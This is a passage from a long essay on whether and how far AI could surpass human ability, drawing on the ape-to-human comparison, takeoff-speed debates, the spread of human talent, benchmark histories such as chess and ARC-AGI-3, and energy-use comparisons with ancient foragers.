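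Two of the writers' conclusions still hold. First, nothing about the human brain suggests that it is the best possible brain, and Carlsmith lists limits that a machine need not share, including the size of the skull, a power supply of about 20 watts and neurons that fire at most a few hundred times a second. Second, the human case shows that a small difference in design can have enormous effects if it makes something new possible, as the capacity for culture did. The one clear example we have therefore counts against the claim that a slightly better mind can only ever be slightly more powerful.

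A machine that surpassed human minds by as much as human minds surpass those of chimpanzees might open up something as important as culture, or it might be more able than humans but not in charge, like a chimpanzee among monkeys. The comparison between species gives no figure for the gap between humans and advanced AI, and it doesn't show how likely either outcome is.

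## Can the step from ape to human be repeated?

Anyone who expects machines to surpass people as people surpass chimpanzees has to assume that a second step of that kind is possible. Vinding denies this. He argues that humans went from having no symbolic language or technology that builds on itself to having some, and that such a step can happen only once. David Deutsch, a physicist who helped found quantum computing, goes further and holds that no mind could understand anything that people can't. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, expects AI to become extremely powerful, but doubts that we can infer from the history of apes and humans how suddenly this will happen.

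### From none to some

Vinding calls each of the two changes a "zero-to-one" difference. Chimpanzees have no language for stating and storing complex ideas, so they have no physics, while people can calculate where the planets will be far into the future. Chimpanzees use tools and sometimes shape them, but only humans keep improving the tools they inherit. Chimpanzees get their energy only from food, whereas humanity also harvests hundreds of quintillions of joules a year from other sources.

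According to Vinding, later progress can't match these steps. Astronomers can only slightly improve their predictions of a planet's position, because those predictions are already very good. Biologists can refine the theory of evolution but can't discover it a second time.

He draws on two other writers to argue that people could understand much about a superior machine. In response to the idea that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, the economist Robin Hanson says that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they "seem incapable of any abstract comprehension". He argues that a mind that can think abstractly, and that knows a lot about minds in general, can understand much about minds more capable than itself. The technology writer Ramez Naam's example is a Matrioshka brain, an imagined computer built around an entire star. A physicist could work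 out how much computing it could do before the star died and how long messages would take to travel between two of them, whereas chimpanzees have no comparable knowledge of human politics.

This argument shows that language can be invented for the first time only once, but not that language was the last invention of its kind. There were earlier ones, such as multicellular bodies, and no creature living before language could have known that it lacked language.

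Copying minds is a candidate for another first. *Superintelligence 5* notes that people could duplicate a digital mind as often as they liked, and that some such minds could share memories. Humans can't copy a trained mind, so every child has to spend many years learning what others already know. By Vinding's own standard, going from no copying to copying is a step from none to some. He could answer that copying is only a faster form of teaching, but someone could equally describe language as a better form of the calls and gestures that apes already use. Whether a change counts as a first depends partly on how one describes it.

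An unprecedented change can also come from a small difference in degree. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a forum post about human evolution, suggests that the decisive event may have come when ideas began to spread faster than they died out. Suppose each person who knows a technique passes it on to 0.9 others on average. If 100 people know it at first, only about 12 will learn it in the twentieth round of teaching. If each person passes it on to 1.1 others, about 670 will. A small difference in how well people teach can therefore decide whether a group loses its techniques or can build on them. If human culture began this way, a modest improvement in some other ability might cross another threshold, though nobody knows whether there is one.

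Vinding's stronger point is that human power came largely from culture. He concludes that a better "brain" in one machine would not repeat the step from ape to human on its own, so a sudden leap by a single AI system is unlikely. This is a good reason to doubt that an isolated machine would transform the world. But AI developers train their systems on a large part of what humanity has written, so these systems start with much of the knowledge that early humans lacked.

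### Universal explainers

Deutsch's argument starts from a result in the theory of computing. In the 1930s Turing described a simple machine that could carry out any step-by-step calculation, given the right instructions and enough time and memory. Computer scientists call such a machine universal. Turing modelled it on a clerk working with pencil and paper, and a person can follow the same steps: read a symbol, look up the rule for it, write another symbol and move on. A patient person with enough paper could therefore run any program that an AI runs, and in this sense no computer can calculate anything that a person can't.

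Explaining something takes more than calculation, and in *The Beginning of Infinity* David Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, able to explain anything that has an explanation. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a forum post, quotes the main passage, which responds to the astrophysicist Martin Rees's speculation that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. Deutsch replies that if the obstacle is speed or memory, people can overcome it with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. If no amount of automation could overcome it, he argues, then part of the world has no explanation, and he compares believing this to "an appeal to the supernatural". He guesses that every true AI would also be a universal explainer, and so would not differ in kind from a person.

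Deutsch argues in *David Deutsch*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that people could gain the abilities another mind might get from hardware that humans lack, such as a brain region for a kind of mathematical insight unknown to us. Such a region would affect the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals, so a person fitted with a device that produced the same signals and chemicals would gain the insight. Deutsch also guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind, although installing one would require intricate changes to its neurons.

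The weak point in Deutsch's argument is his claim that a permanent limit on human understanding would make part of the world inexplicable. Something can have an explanation that a particular mind can't grasp. No chimpanzee can understand quantum theory, but that doesn't make it supernatural. Deutsch can reply that chimpanzees don't explain anything, whereas people do, and that there is no further step beyond being able to explain. But whether there is a further step is the point in dispute, and introspection can't settle it. A commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* points out that if there were an idea humans can't think of, they couldn't give it as an example.

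Patel presses Deutsch on differences among people, citing a survey in which 21 to 24% of Americans fell into the lowest level of literacy, meaning they could not do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence. He asks whether these people could explain quantum computing. Deutsch says they could if they wanted to and learned enough of the surrounding culture, unless they had serious brain damage. "Universal" therefore describes what a mind could do with as much teaching as it needed. Two universal explainers might still differ enormously in what they achieve in a lifetime, so even if Deutsch is right, his claim doesn't limit how far an AI could outperform people in practice.

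### Time and working memory

Turing's result assumes unlimited time, which no person has. At one step a second, without sleep, a person needs about 32 years to carry out a billion steps. A processor running at one gigahertz, or a billion cycles a second, needs about one second if it completes one step per cycle. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers does roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for each word or part of a word it writes. At one operation a second, a person would need over 6,000 years to do that many by hand.

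Deutsch accepts that time matters. He tells Patel that some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, would take us longer than the age of the universe to solve. But he argues that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. This may be true, but it changes the comparison to one between an AI and a person with added hardware.

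A person can also follow the steps without understanding them. Another commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* gives the example of a kindergartner, who could learn to manipulate the symbols of formal logic without knowing what they were for. If the child forgot a rule, he could not work it out again and might not notice that it was missing. Someone who worked through an AI's program by hand could likewise get a correct answer without knowing why it was correct.

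Working memory may also limit which ideas people find at all. Paper can store any number of facts, but a person still has to notice which ones belong together. Suppose that eight facts out of a hundred jointly explain some puzzle, and that no smaller group of them gives any hint. In principle, a person could find the eight by writing the facts on cards and checking every set of eight, but there are about 186 billion sets, so this would take almost 6,000 years at one set a second. A mind that could consider all hundred facts at once might see the connection directly.

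Apes may face a limit like this, which would explain why some chimpanzees never learn to crack nuts. People get around their limit by grouping facts under a name, which then takes up only one place in memory. A pupil can use the idea of gravity without thinking of all the observations behind it. Scientists have used this method for centuries to understand more with the same brains, and nobody has shown where it stops working. But someone must first spot each useful group, and a mind with a larger working memory would have an advantage in doing so.

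### Talents that humans may lack

Bostrom's idea of quality superintelligence, a mind that can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, rests partly on differences among people. People with congenital amusia can't recognise or hum simple tunes, although they function normally in other ways. Others have similar trouble understanding social situations. Bostrom takes these cases as evidence that such skills depend on specialised brain circuits, and that general intelligence doesn't fully replace a missing circuit. The human species as a whole could likewise lack talents that other minds might have.

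Someone with amusia can learn about the deficit from people who hear tunes normally. Humanity has had nobody to compare itself with, so we might not notice a talent that we all lacked. Yudkowsky has suggested a possible example, a brain region that would process computer code the way our visual system processes scenes. A mind with this region might see errors in a program as easily as we see that a chair is blocking a door, whereas human programmers have to search for them line by line.

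Deutsch's answer about hardware applies here too, since people could in principle build a device to supply the missing talent. But they would first have to discover that the talent existed and learn how it works, and until then an AI that had it would be ahead of them. The cases Bostrom cites make such talents plausible, but they don't show how many there are or how much difference they would make.

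### Knowing the rules and predicting the moves

Hanson and Naam are right that general laws apply to every mind, however intelligent, but we can know these laws without knowing what a mind will do. A good chess player can learn how an engine searches for moves and scores positions, but still can't predict which move it will choose in a hard position. Anyone who could reliably predict its moves could play them and would be just as strong. The player can, however, confidently predict that they will lose to a much stronger engine, since against one rated 700 Elo points higher they can expect to score less than 2% of the points.

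The comparison with chimpanzees therefore contains two claims, one about understanding and one about power. Vinding has a good case against the first, because people could know far more about a superintelligent machine than chimpanzees know about people, including physical limits that it could not break. The writers who warn about AI care mainly about the second. Understanding alone gives little protection against a stronger opponent, just as gorillas would still lose their forests if they understood why people were cutting them down.

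### What evolution selected for

Humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago, and human abilities then grew very fast by the standards of evolution. Some people infer that AI will also make a sudden leap. In "Takeoff Speeds" (2018), Christiano offers a different explanation for the human case, which the AI researcher Richard Ngo quotes at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020).

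Christiano argues that simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at designing technology, doing science and building on the knowledge of others, but that there was little selection for such changes. Natural selection favours whatever helps an animal leave descendants in its present surroundings, and these skills do little for a chimpanzee, even if they would matter many generations later. Selection also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge even when their group gains a lot. Once such skills began to help our ancestors leave descendants, selection could favour them and produce rapid change.

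Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, gives an analogy in the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. A physics student learns physics steadily for years, then needs abstract algebra for a research problem and picks it up quickly because he already knows so much mathematics. A graph of his progress in algebra alone would show a sudden jump. Similarly, on Christiano's account, the step from ape to human looks sudden because we are measuring a skill that evolution did not select for until late.

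AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage. Christiano therefore expects them to find simple improvements as they go, and systems well below the human level to be far more useful than chimpanzees. He predicts that the world economy will double within four years before it first doubles within one year. He calls this a "slow takeoff", although the economy would have to grow by an average of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% in recent decades. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

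Yudkowsky replied in a 2021 exchange with Christiano. He thinks that what evolution found matters more than what it was selecting for, because brains that evolved for chipping flint and outwitting rivals could also build nuclear power stations. He argues that few genes can have changed along the way, so there must be designs in which a small change adds many abilities at once, and AI developers could find one too. He also denies that a machine with 95% of the necessary technology must have even 10% of the effect, pointing out that chimpanzees don't build spaceships that get a tenth of the way to the Moon.

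The human case shows that such designs exist, but not that developers would reach one suddenly, since Yudkowsky himself accepts that progress should look at least somewhat different when people aim for general ability. AI systems have also found many paying users while still doing much ordinary work worse than people, which fits Christiano's account better than the comparison with chimpanzees. Yudkowsky can still answer that these systems lack the decisive design and that the leap will come when someone finds it.

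Ngo gives the most systematic reply to Christiano. He first asks whether simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and gives this a 50% chance. One alternative is that culture is of little use to animals whose other skills are below the human level. He cites work suggesting that culture's value rises steeply with the accuracy of copying. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill passes through about ten learners on average before someone gets it wrong, and at 95% it passes through about twenty. If this alternative is right, the jump from ape to human came from the nature of culture itself, and selecting for culture all along would not have made it more gradual.

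Ngo also asks whether AI developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement, and he gives this only a 30% chance. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of simple ones. Developers also leave most details of a modern AI system to automatic training. If they train the system on whatever is easiest to measure, training could miss an important ability for much the same reason that evolution did. Shah objects that people can plan ahead, unlike evolution. Ngo says his percentages are rough guesses, but his examples show that aiming at usefulness doesn't guarantee steady progress towards it.

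In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope points to another difference between evolution and AI training. Each animal learns for a lifetime and then dies, taking nearly all of its learning with it, so the first species that could pass its learning on stood to gain a lot. AI developers don't throw away everything a system has learned each time they make a small change to its design, so Pope calls human evolution "a very bad reference class" for AI training. *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* answers that our ancestors may already have been passing on as much as was worth the effort before some other change made learning more valuable. If so, they did not stand to gain much by passing on more, and the human jump needs another explanation.

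### How abrupt and how large

The debate mixes two questions. One is how abruptly machines will surpass people, and the other is how far they will eventually go. The four main positions combine the answers differently:

| | How the next step comes | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Vinding | Gradually, through culture and technology | More of what people already have |
| Deutsch | In a jump, when a program first becomes a universal explainer | No further in kind than people |
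| Christiano | Over several years, with great changes along the way | Far beyond people |
| Yudkowsky | Suddenly, perhaps with little earlier effect on the economy | Far beyond people |

A gradual change can be larger than an abrupt one. An ability that doubles every year grows 1,024-fold in ten years, far more than one that jumps tenfold overnight and then stops growing. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares gradual AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher or lower than those beside it, but the slope is still dangerously steep. The post discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. He expects significantly superhuman systems within a year after that.

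Christiano's argument about what evolution selected for in chimpanzees concerns only how abrupt the change will be. If he is right, people are more likely to see powerful AI coming, but it could still end up just as far ahead of humans. How far it goes depends on whether there are further thresholds like language and culture, and on how much greater speed and memory can achieve without another threshold.

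## How wide is the range of ability among people, and can it serve as a measure?

Differences among people offer another way to judge how capable machines could become, because people belong to one species and can attempt the same tasks. Yudkowsky places people close together on his line of intelligence. In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, he calls the distance from "village idiot" to Einstein "tiny, in the space of brain designs", and says Einstein may have had a few minor genetic "engine tweaks".

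Two years earlier, Yudkowsky had shown the line at a conference, where the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein "should be way off on the right". Yudkowsky, who reserved that side for imagined minds such as a computer the size of Jupiter, was speechless. He had known the idea of such a computer since he was twelve, and he attributed the disagreement to culture. He also admitted that arguing from science fiction is a fallacy.

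Both men could be right, because "distance" has several meanings. Distance in brain design is how much one brain would have to change to become the other. Distance in performance is how much more one person achieves than the other at some task. Distance in effort is how much work developers need to take a machine from one person's level to the other's. Yudkowsky was writing about design, and Hofstadter may have had performance in mind.

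### Similar brains, different results

Small differences in design can accompany large differences in performance. *The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, gives running as an example. All runners' bodies have nearly the same design, but the fastest people run 100 metres twice as fast as mediocre runners and a mile four times as fast. The spread can be wider in mental work. The physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored nothing and one scored 100. These people were all good enough to enter their field, so the whole population presumably varies more.

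Simpler abilities vary less among people than achievements do. In 1935 the psychologist David Wechsler compared the best and worst of every thousand people at capacities that have a natural unit, and often found that the best were only two or three times as good as the worst. These differences could produce a much wider range of achievement if achievements depend on several capacities multiplied together. If there were five such capacities, and the best person were 2.5 times as good as the worst at each, the best would produce almost 100 times as much.

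Even if only a few tweaks separate a genius from an average person, AI Impacts warns against inferring that developers would need only a few to take a machine across the same distance. Every generation brings new genetic mutations, and many of those that affect the brain do harm. Natural selection removes them only gradually, so at any time some people carry more of them than others. People would therefore differ noticeably in ability whether the human brain was easy or almost impossible to improve.

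AI Impacts compares a harmful mutation to breaking a random part of a machine. The machine will often work worse, but that doesn't mean it was easy to design, or that adding a random part would make it better. In the extreme case, a brain-dead person has much the same brain structure as a living one, but that similarity doesn't make the step from one to the other easy to engineer. If harmful mutations cause most of the variation, Einstein's brain was a human brain with unusually few faults, and gives little guidance on how to build something better.

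### Years to cross the human range

Machines that have already crossed the human range provide more direct evidence about effort. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the start of the crossing to 1957, when a program played at a beginner's level, about 800 Elo. The crossing ended 49 years later, in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902, passing the 2851 of Garry Kasparov, then the highest-rated player. Deep Blue beat Kasparov earlier, in 1997, but winning one match does not establish a higher rating.

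AI took more than 30 years to cross the human range in Go, according to Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). Programs were better than beginners by 1987, and AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player in 2017. Checkers took about 38 years, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020). That period ended in 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before illness made him withdraw. The table adds the strategy video game StarCraft, from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020), and naming the objects in photographs, from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020).

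| | Years from first attempt to beginner or untrained person | Years from there to top or trained person |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 | about 49 |
| Go | under 19 | over 30 |
| Checkers | about 4 | about 38 |
| StarCraft | about 0 | about 21 |
| Naming objects in photographs | over 14 | 3 |

The four games contradict the idea that a machine at the bottom of the human range is nearly at the top, but the photograph test fits it well. Practice is a likely reason for the difference. Someone who has just learned the rules of chess has almost no skill, so even a crude program can match them. An "untrained" person in the photograph test has been recognising objects since infancy, so the bottom of the human range is already high. Language and common sense resemble vision in this respect, which would suggest that machines take a long time to reach the human range in those areas and then cross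 it quickly, though the photograph test is only one case and therefore weak evidence.

Progress in chess did not speed up or stall as programs passed people. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives the best program of 1984 a rating of 1631, which implies that programs gained about 31 points a year up to 1984, 58 a year from then until 2006, and 47 a year from 2006 to 2020. The early figures are rough. The number of years programs took to cross the human range also depended on how fast hardware improved. Vinding notes that computing power grew about a millionfold between the first programs that could beat a novice and Deep Blue. Crossing the same range would take fewer years if developers could add computing power faster.

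### The 2025 concession

In 2025 a critic wrote online that recent AI had shown the "village idiot" chart to be "completely wrong". Yudkowsky replied that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". But he added that crossing it had taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or a little over five years, and that machines had arguably reached the lower end of the range only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024. He also pointed out that he had won a clear bet against his peers on this question.

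People who discussed this reply disagreed about what Yudkowsky had conceded. Some had read the 2008 essay as a claim about how much room there is above Einstein, which the pace of recent progress doesn't affect. He then confirmed that he had changed his view only of the time from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein" (effort, in the terms used here), and not of the room above Einstein (design).

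Five years is short compared with AI's history but long compared with some predictions. One participant who had worked with Yudkowsky recalled understanding him to expect AI to go from almost useless to overwhelming within days, weeks or months. A plan that relied on five years of gradually improving systems would fail if the crossing took a month.

Others defended the original picture by arguing that language models are a special case. These models learn by imitating human writing, which quickly takes them to roughly human level, but going further is harder because there is far less writing by geniuses to imitate. On this account, a system that learned differently might still cross the range very fast. One critic answered that measured progress had not slowed after the initial rise. Some also doubted whether the models had reached the lower end of the range at all, since they failed at some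 things almost anyone can do while surpassing experts at others.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to estimate when AI models pass different groups of people by placing those groups on a scale that researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind had built to compare AI models and tests. On technical and scientific tests, leading models passed the average person in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in the relevant field in 2025. The Lab forecast that models would reach the top human performers in October 2027. The average person scored 0.55 on the scale, the expert 2.54 and the top performer 4.53, which puts the expert exactly halfway between the other two.

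These positions are uncertain. Most groups had only two to four test results, and the lab excluded 8 of the 38 tests because they were easy for people but hard for AI. With those tests included, the average person ranked above the experts, because researchers had tested ordinary people mainly on common sense and experts mainly on difficult science. The forecast also used no model later than GPT-5. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture, by July 2026. If that counts as the top of the human range in mathematics, AI took about two years to reach it from GPT-4o.

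### ARC-AGI-3

At the same time, GPT-5.6 Sol was doing badly on puzzles that ordinary people can solve. The puzzles came from ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation ARC Prize launched in March 2026. It is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best score around the start of June was 1.5%.

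Part of the weakness came from the software around the model. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. ARC Prize now reports results for two setups. In the Standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the Provider Adapter setup, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations.

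ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% on the Standard setup and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% in November, also with an adapter (Faisal 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). It scored 70.3% on the Standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026). Models therefore went from near zero to a perfect score within eight months of the benchmark's launch, but only on the more generous setup, with an adapter.

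ARC-AGI-3's human baseline comes from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among those who completed it. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than this on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC-AGI-3 therefore shows how quickly models rose from below nearly everyone to above the typical person, but not how they compare with the best puzzle-solvers. Its scores are capped at 100%, so they can't measure any further lead.

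People come out ahead on price, however. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the test, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game before bonuses.

### Standard deviations and ranks

Forecasters also use the range of human ability to measure abilities above it, and IQ is the familiar example. An IQ score is a person's rank in the population converted into standard deviations, the usual measure of how spread out scores are, with each one counted as 15 points. If scores follow a normal distribution, about one person in 740 scores 145 or more. A score of 145 doesn't mean that someone is 45% better at reasoning than the average person, because the score reflects only rank.

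*What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, applies this measure to machines. In a profession of two million people, someone three standard deviations above the median ranks about 2,700th, and someone four above ranks about 63rd. The best person is just below five. Someone at six would be the best person from 500 Earths, each with two million people in the profession, and someone at seven would be the best from 400,000 such Earths.

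Redwood estimates that AI gains a little over one standard deviation for every tenfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. One piece of evidence is that GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 on exams designed for people. Redwood expects roughly a millionfold increase in the first year after AI takes over AI research, which would put systems about six standard deviations above the best people. It stresses that the error bars are huge.

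Ranks stop being useful sooner, because a rank counts the people who are better, and once nobody is better, we can extend the scale only by imagining more people. Redwood thinks that today's best possible Go program would easily beat the best human from a billion Earths, and that perhaps no number of Earths would produce a human who could match it. It guesses that human variation ends somewhere between seven and nine standard deviations, because human brains have physical limits.

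### A definition in human units

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) turns the ruler into a definition of superintelligence. On nearly every cognitive task, the system must lead the best humans by twice as much as those humans lead the median professional. Unlike the definitions of Good and Bostrom, this one says how far above people a system must be. A footnote gives the calculation:

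s(AI) − s(best human) = 2 × [s(best human) − s(median professional)]

Here s is a person's or system's position in standard deviations. To find it for an AI, one imagines an endless population generated by the same process that produced actual humans, for example on parallel Earths. One then finds the percentage of that population that the AI outperforms and converts it into standard deviations using the normal distribution.

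In Redwood's profession of two million people, the best person is about five standard deviations above the median, so a superintelligence would have to be fifteen above the median. That is ten standard deviations above the best human, while Redwood expects AI to be six above the best human a year after it takes over AI research. Finding a person fifteen standard deviations above the median by chance would take around 10^44 Earths.

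If human ability really ends at seven to nine standard deviations above the mean, the calculation breaks down, because no number of Earths would produce a person above that limit. A machine slightly better than the best possible human would outperform 100% of even an endless sample. The normal distribution assigns infinitely many standard deviations to 100%, so the machine would pass any threshold set in standard deviations, however small its lead. Avoiding this requires extending the bell curve beyond any possible person, and the size of the gap then depends on the assumed curve.

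The "median professional" is also partly hypothetical. The AI Futures Project defines it as the median performer if everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance exam, had professional training in the task. It chose this standard so that the requirement would not depend on how large or selective each profession is.

### Twice the gap in chess

Chess makes it possible to try the definition with real numbers. The Elo rating supplies the unit through this formula:

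E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁) / 400))

E is the first player's expected share of the points, R₁ is that player's rating and R₂ is the opponent's. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. Equally rated players expect 50% each, while a player rated 400 rating points above the opponent expects about 91%.

If ratings follow a bell curve, measuring in Elo points gives the same answer as measuring in standard deviations, because each standard deviation is worth the same number of points. The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. The threshold for superintelligence is 2882 plus twice the difference between 2882 and the lower anchor, which is the rating chosen for the median professional.

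| Lower anchor | Gap to 2882 | Mark for superintelligence | Best human's expected score against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2500, a strong professional | 382 | 3646 | 1.2% |
| 2200, a common threshold for professional level | 682 | 4246 | 0.04% |
| 2000, a strong amateur | 882 | 4646 | 0.004% |

Lowering the anchor by one point raises the mark by two. Moving the anchor from a strong professional to a strong amateur therefore adds 1,000 points, which is more than the distance between that amateur and Carlsen. Under the AI Futures Project's standard, the anchor should probably be low, since people who become chess professionals are unusually talented and most people who take the SAT would not reach 2500 even with professional training.

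The upper anchor can move too. AI Impacts thinks the human record is probably higher than it would have been without chess programs, because top players learn from them. Each point the record gains this way raises the mark by three points if the median professional does not improve.

### The limit of chess play

Vinding cites estimates that perfect play would have a rating of about 3600. The mark of 3646 is within the error of such an estimate, but 4646 is far beyond it. The formula gives a player at 4646 more than 99% of the points against one at 3600. Nobody could achieve this against a perfect player, who would take at least half the points from any opponent over pairs of games with the colours reversed. If 3600 is right, even perfect play would fail to count as superintelligent with any anchor below 2523.

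Engine ratings are a reason for caution about 3600 as the rating of a perfect player. In July 2020 the Swedish Chess Computer Association rated the best engine at 3558, up from 3529 the year before, and AI Impacts knew of no particular upper limit. Two more years at that pace would have taken engines past 3600. If 3600 were the exact limit, a perfect player would be expected to score only 56% against the 2020 engine, so that engine would already have been close to perfect.

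The comparison with people is even less certain, because engines earn their ratings mainly by playing other engines, and people earn theirs by playing people. The Elo formula uses only rating differences, so adding 100 points to every engine's rating would not change any prediction about games between engines, but it would increase their apparent lead over Carlsen by 100 points. Only games between people and engines can connect the two scales, and modern engines are so strong that these games provide little information.

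Vinding uses the estimate to argue against Yudkowsky's picture of human ability as a narrow band. A beginner rated about 300 is nearly 2,600 points below Carlsen, who is only about 700 points below perfect play, so the human range in chess is much wider than the gap above it. This is a fair objection to drawing every human ability that way. But a 700-point gap is still decisive, since Carlsen could expect to score less than 2% against a perfect player. The size of the gap also depends on the game. It is smaller where the best humans already make almost no mistakes, because a better player has little to exploit.

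Checkers has an even firmer ceiling. In 2007 the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his team proved that both sides can guarantee a draw from the starting position, and produced a program that does so. No future system can beat that program from the start. A future system could still do better than the program against weaker players, as AI Impacts notes, by setting traps that they are likely to fall into, so systems that never lose can still differ in how often they win.

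The AI Futures Project's definition covers virtually all cognitive tasks, so a few games with low ceilings don't rule out meeting it. Its operational version requires a system to automate 95% of remote jobs at the required level, and nobody knows how many of those jobs have a ceiling just above the best people's performance. Redwood points out that the best AI researchers achieve much more than the median one, which suggests that greater ability still helps at the top of the human range, but it adds that the benefits could diminish soon above that range. Comparing researchers can't show where the limit of research lies, just as human players' ratings alone would not have shown the limit of chess.

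## What does the gap between modern people and their ancestors show?

Differences among people alive today are small beside the change in what humanity can do. Foragers 30,000 years ago could hunt mammoths and set fire to grassland, while people today can alter the climate of the whole planet, yet the two groups have very similar brains. Narayanan and Kapoor use this comparison to argue against placing intelligence on a single line. Their argument has four steps:

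1. The effects of AI depend on power, the ability to change one's environment, rather than on intelligence.
2. Modern people have far more power than their ancestors had before technology.
3. The two groups differ little in biology.
4. Knowledge, tools and technology therefore account for the increase.

They conclude that modern people are in a sense "superintelligent" compared with pre-technological ones, and that biology does not set the limit of human ability. On this view, AI is the latest technology to raise that limit. Vinding uses the same comparison to argue against the analogy with chimpanzees. He places the great leap in language and technology between early humans and today's humans, and presumes that early humans could have learned modern science if someone had taught them.

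The third step depends on which ancestors one chooses. Our species is about 300,000 years old, but human ancestors two million years ago had brains about half the size of ours. The timing of any later changes is less clear. Our ancestors made similar stone handaxes for more than a million years, and their tools began to change much faster after handaxes disappeared, between 300,000 and 200,000 years ago. Some researchers think the brain had improved by then, perhaps with a better working memory.

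According to *The acheulean handaxe*, a paper arguing that genes as well as learning shaped these tools, such an upgrade about 100,000 years ago would explain why signs of modern behaviour appear at several African sites between 90,000 and 70,000 years ago, but not why they then disappeared for thousands of years before returning. If the upgrade happened then, people who had it lived for long periods without the technology. The third step therefore looks reasonable for roughly the last 100,000 years, but not for the whole human past.

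The argument also uses "superintelligent" in an unusual sense. Good and Bostrom were describing a mind, while Narayanan and Kapoor mean people together with everything their society has built. A modern engineer left alone in an Ice Age forest would have no obvious advantage over the people living there, and would probably run out of food sooner.

### The gap in energy

Power can be measured by energy use. A forager who eats about 2,400 kilocalories a day lives on about 116 watts. The table compares today's world with a world of 5 million foragers, a typical population estimate for the time just before farming.

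| | Foragers before farming | People today | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 5 million | 8.2 billion | 1,640 |
| Energy per person | 116 watts of food | 2,500 watts of fuel and electricity | 22 |
| Total | 580 million watts | 20.5 trillion watts | about 35,000 |

The foragers' total is less than the output of one large power station. Today's total is about 650 quintillion joules a year, which agrees with Vinding's figure of "hundreds of quintillions". Most of the gap comes from population growth. Each person today uses only about 22 times as much energy as a forager did, averaged across very rich and very poor countries.

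The calculation leaves out fire, which foragers used for warmth, cooking and clearing land. If fires gave each forager three times as much energy as food did, and we also add food to the modern side, the ratio drops to about 9,000.

It also leaves out knowledge, which determines what people can achieve with a given amount of energy. An electric lamp produces far more light than a campfire using the same power, and a vaccination can save a life with very little energy. But engines and power stations lose much of their fuel's energy as heat.

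The size of the gap depends heavily on the unit. Foragers probably lived 30 to 35 years on average, mainly because so many died in childhood, and the world average is now a little over 70. Measured in years of life, modern people are about twice as well off as their ancestors, rather than 35,000 times.

### How fast economies have grown

The energy figures compare two moments and don't show how growth changed between them. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) treats history as a series of economies, each of which grows at a steady rate until a faster one overtakes it. Hanson tried a simple model that adds the economies together and another, which he prefers, that lets an old economy and a new one help or compete with each other.

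| Economy | Doubling time, preferred model | Doubling time, simpler model |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | 860 years |
| Intermediate stage, from about 1730 | none | 58 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 15 years |

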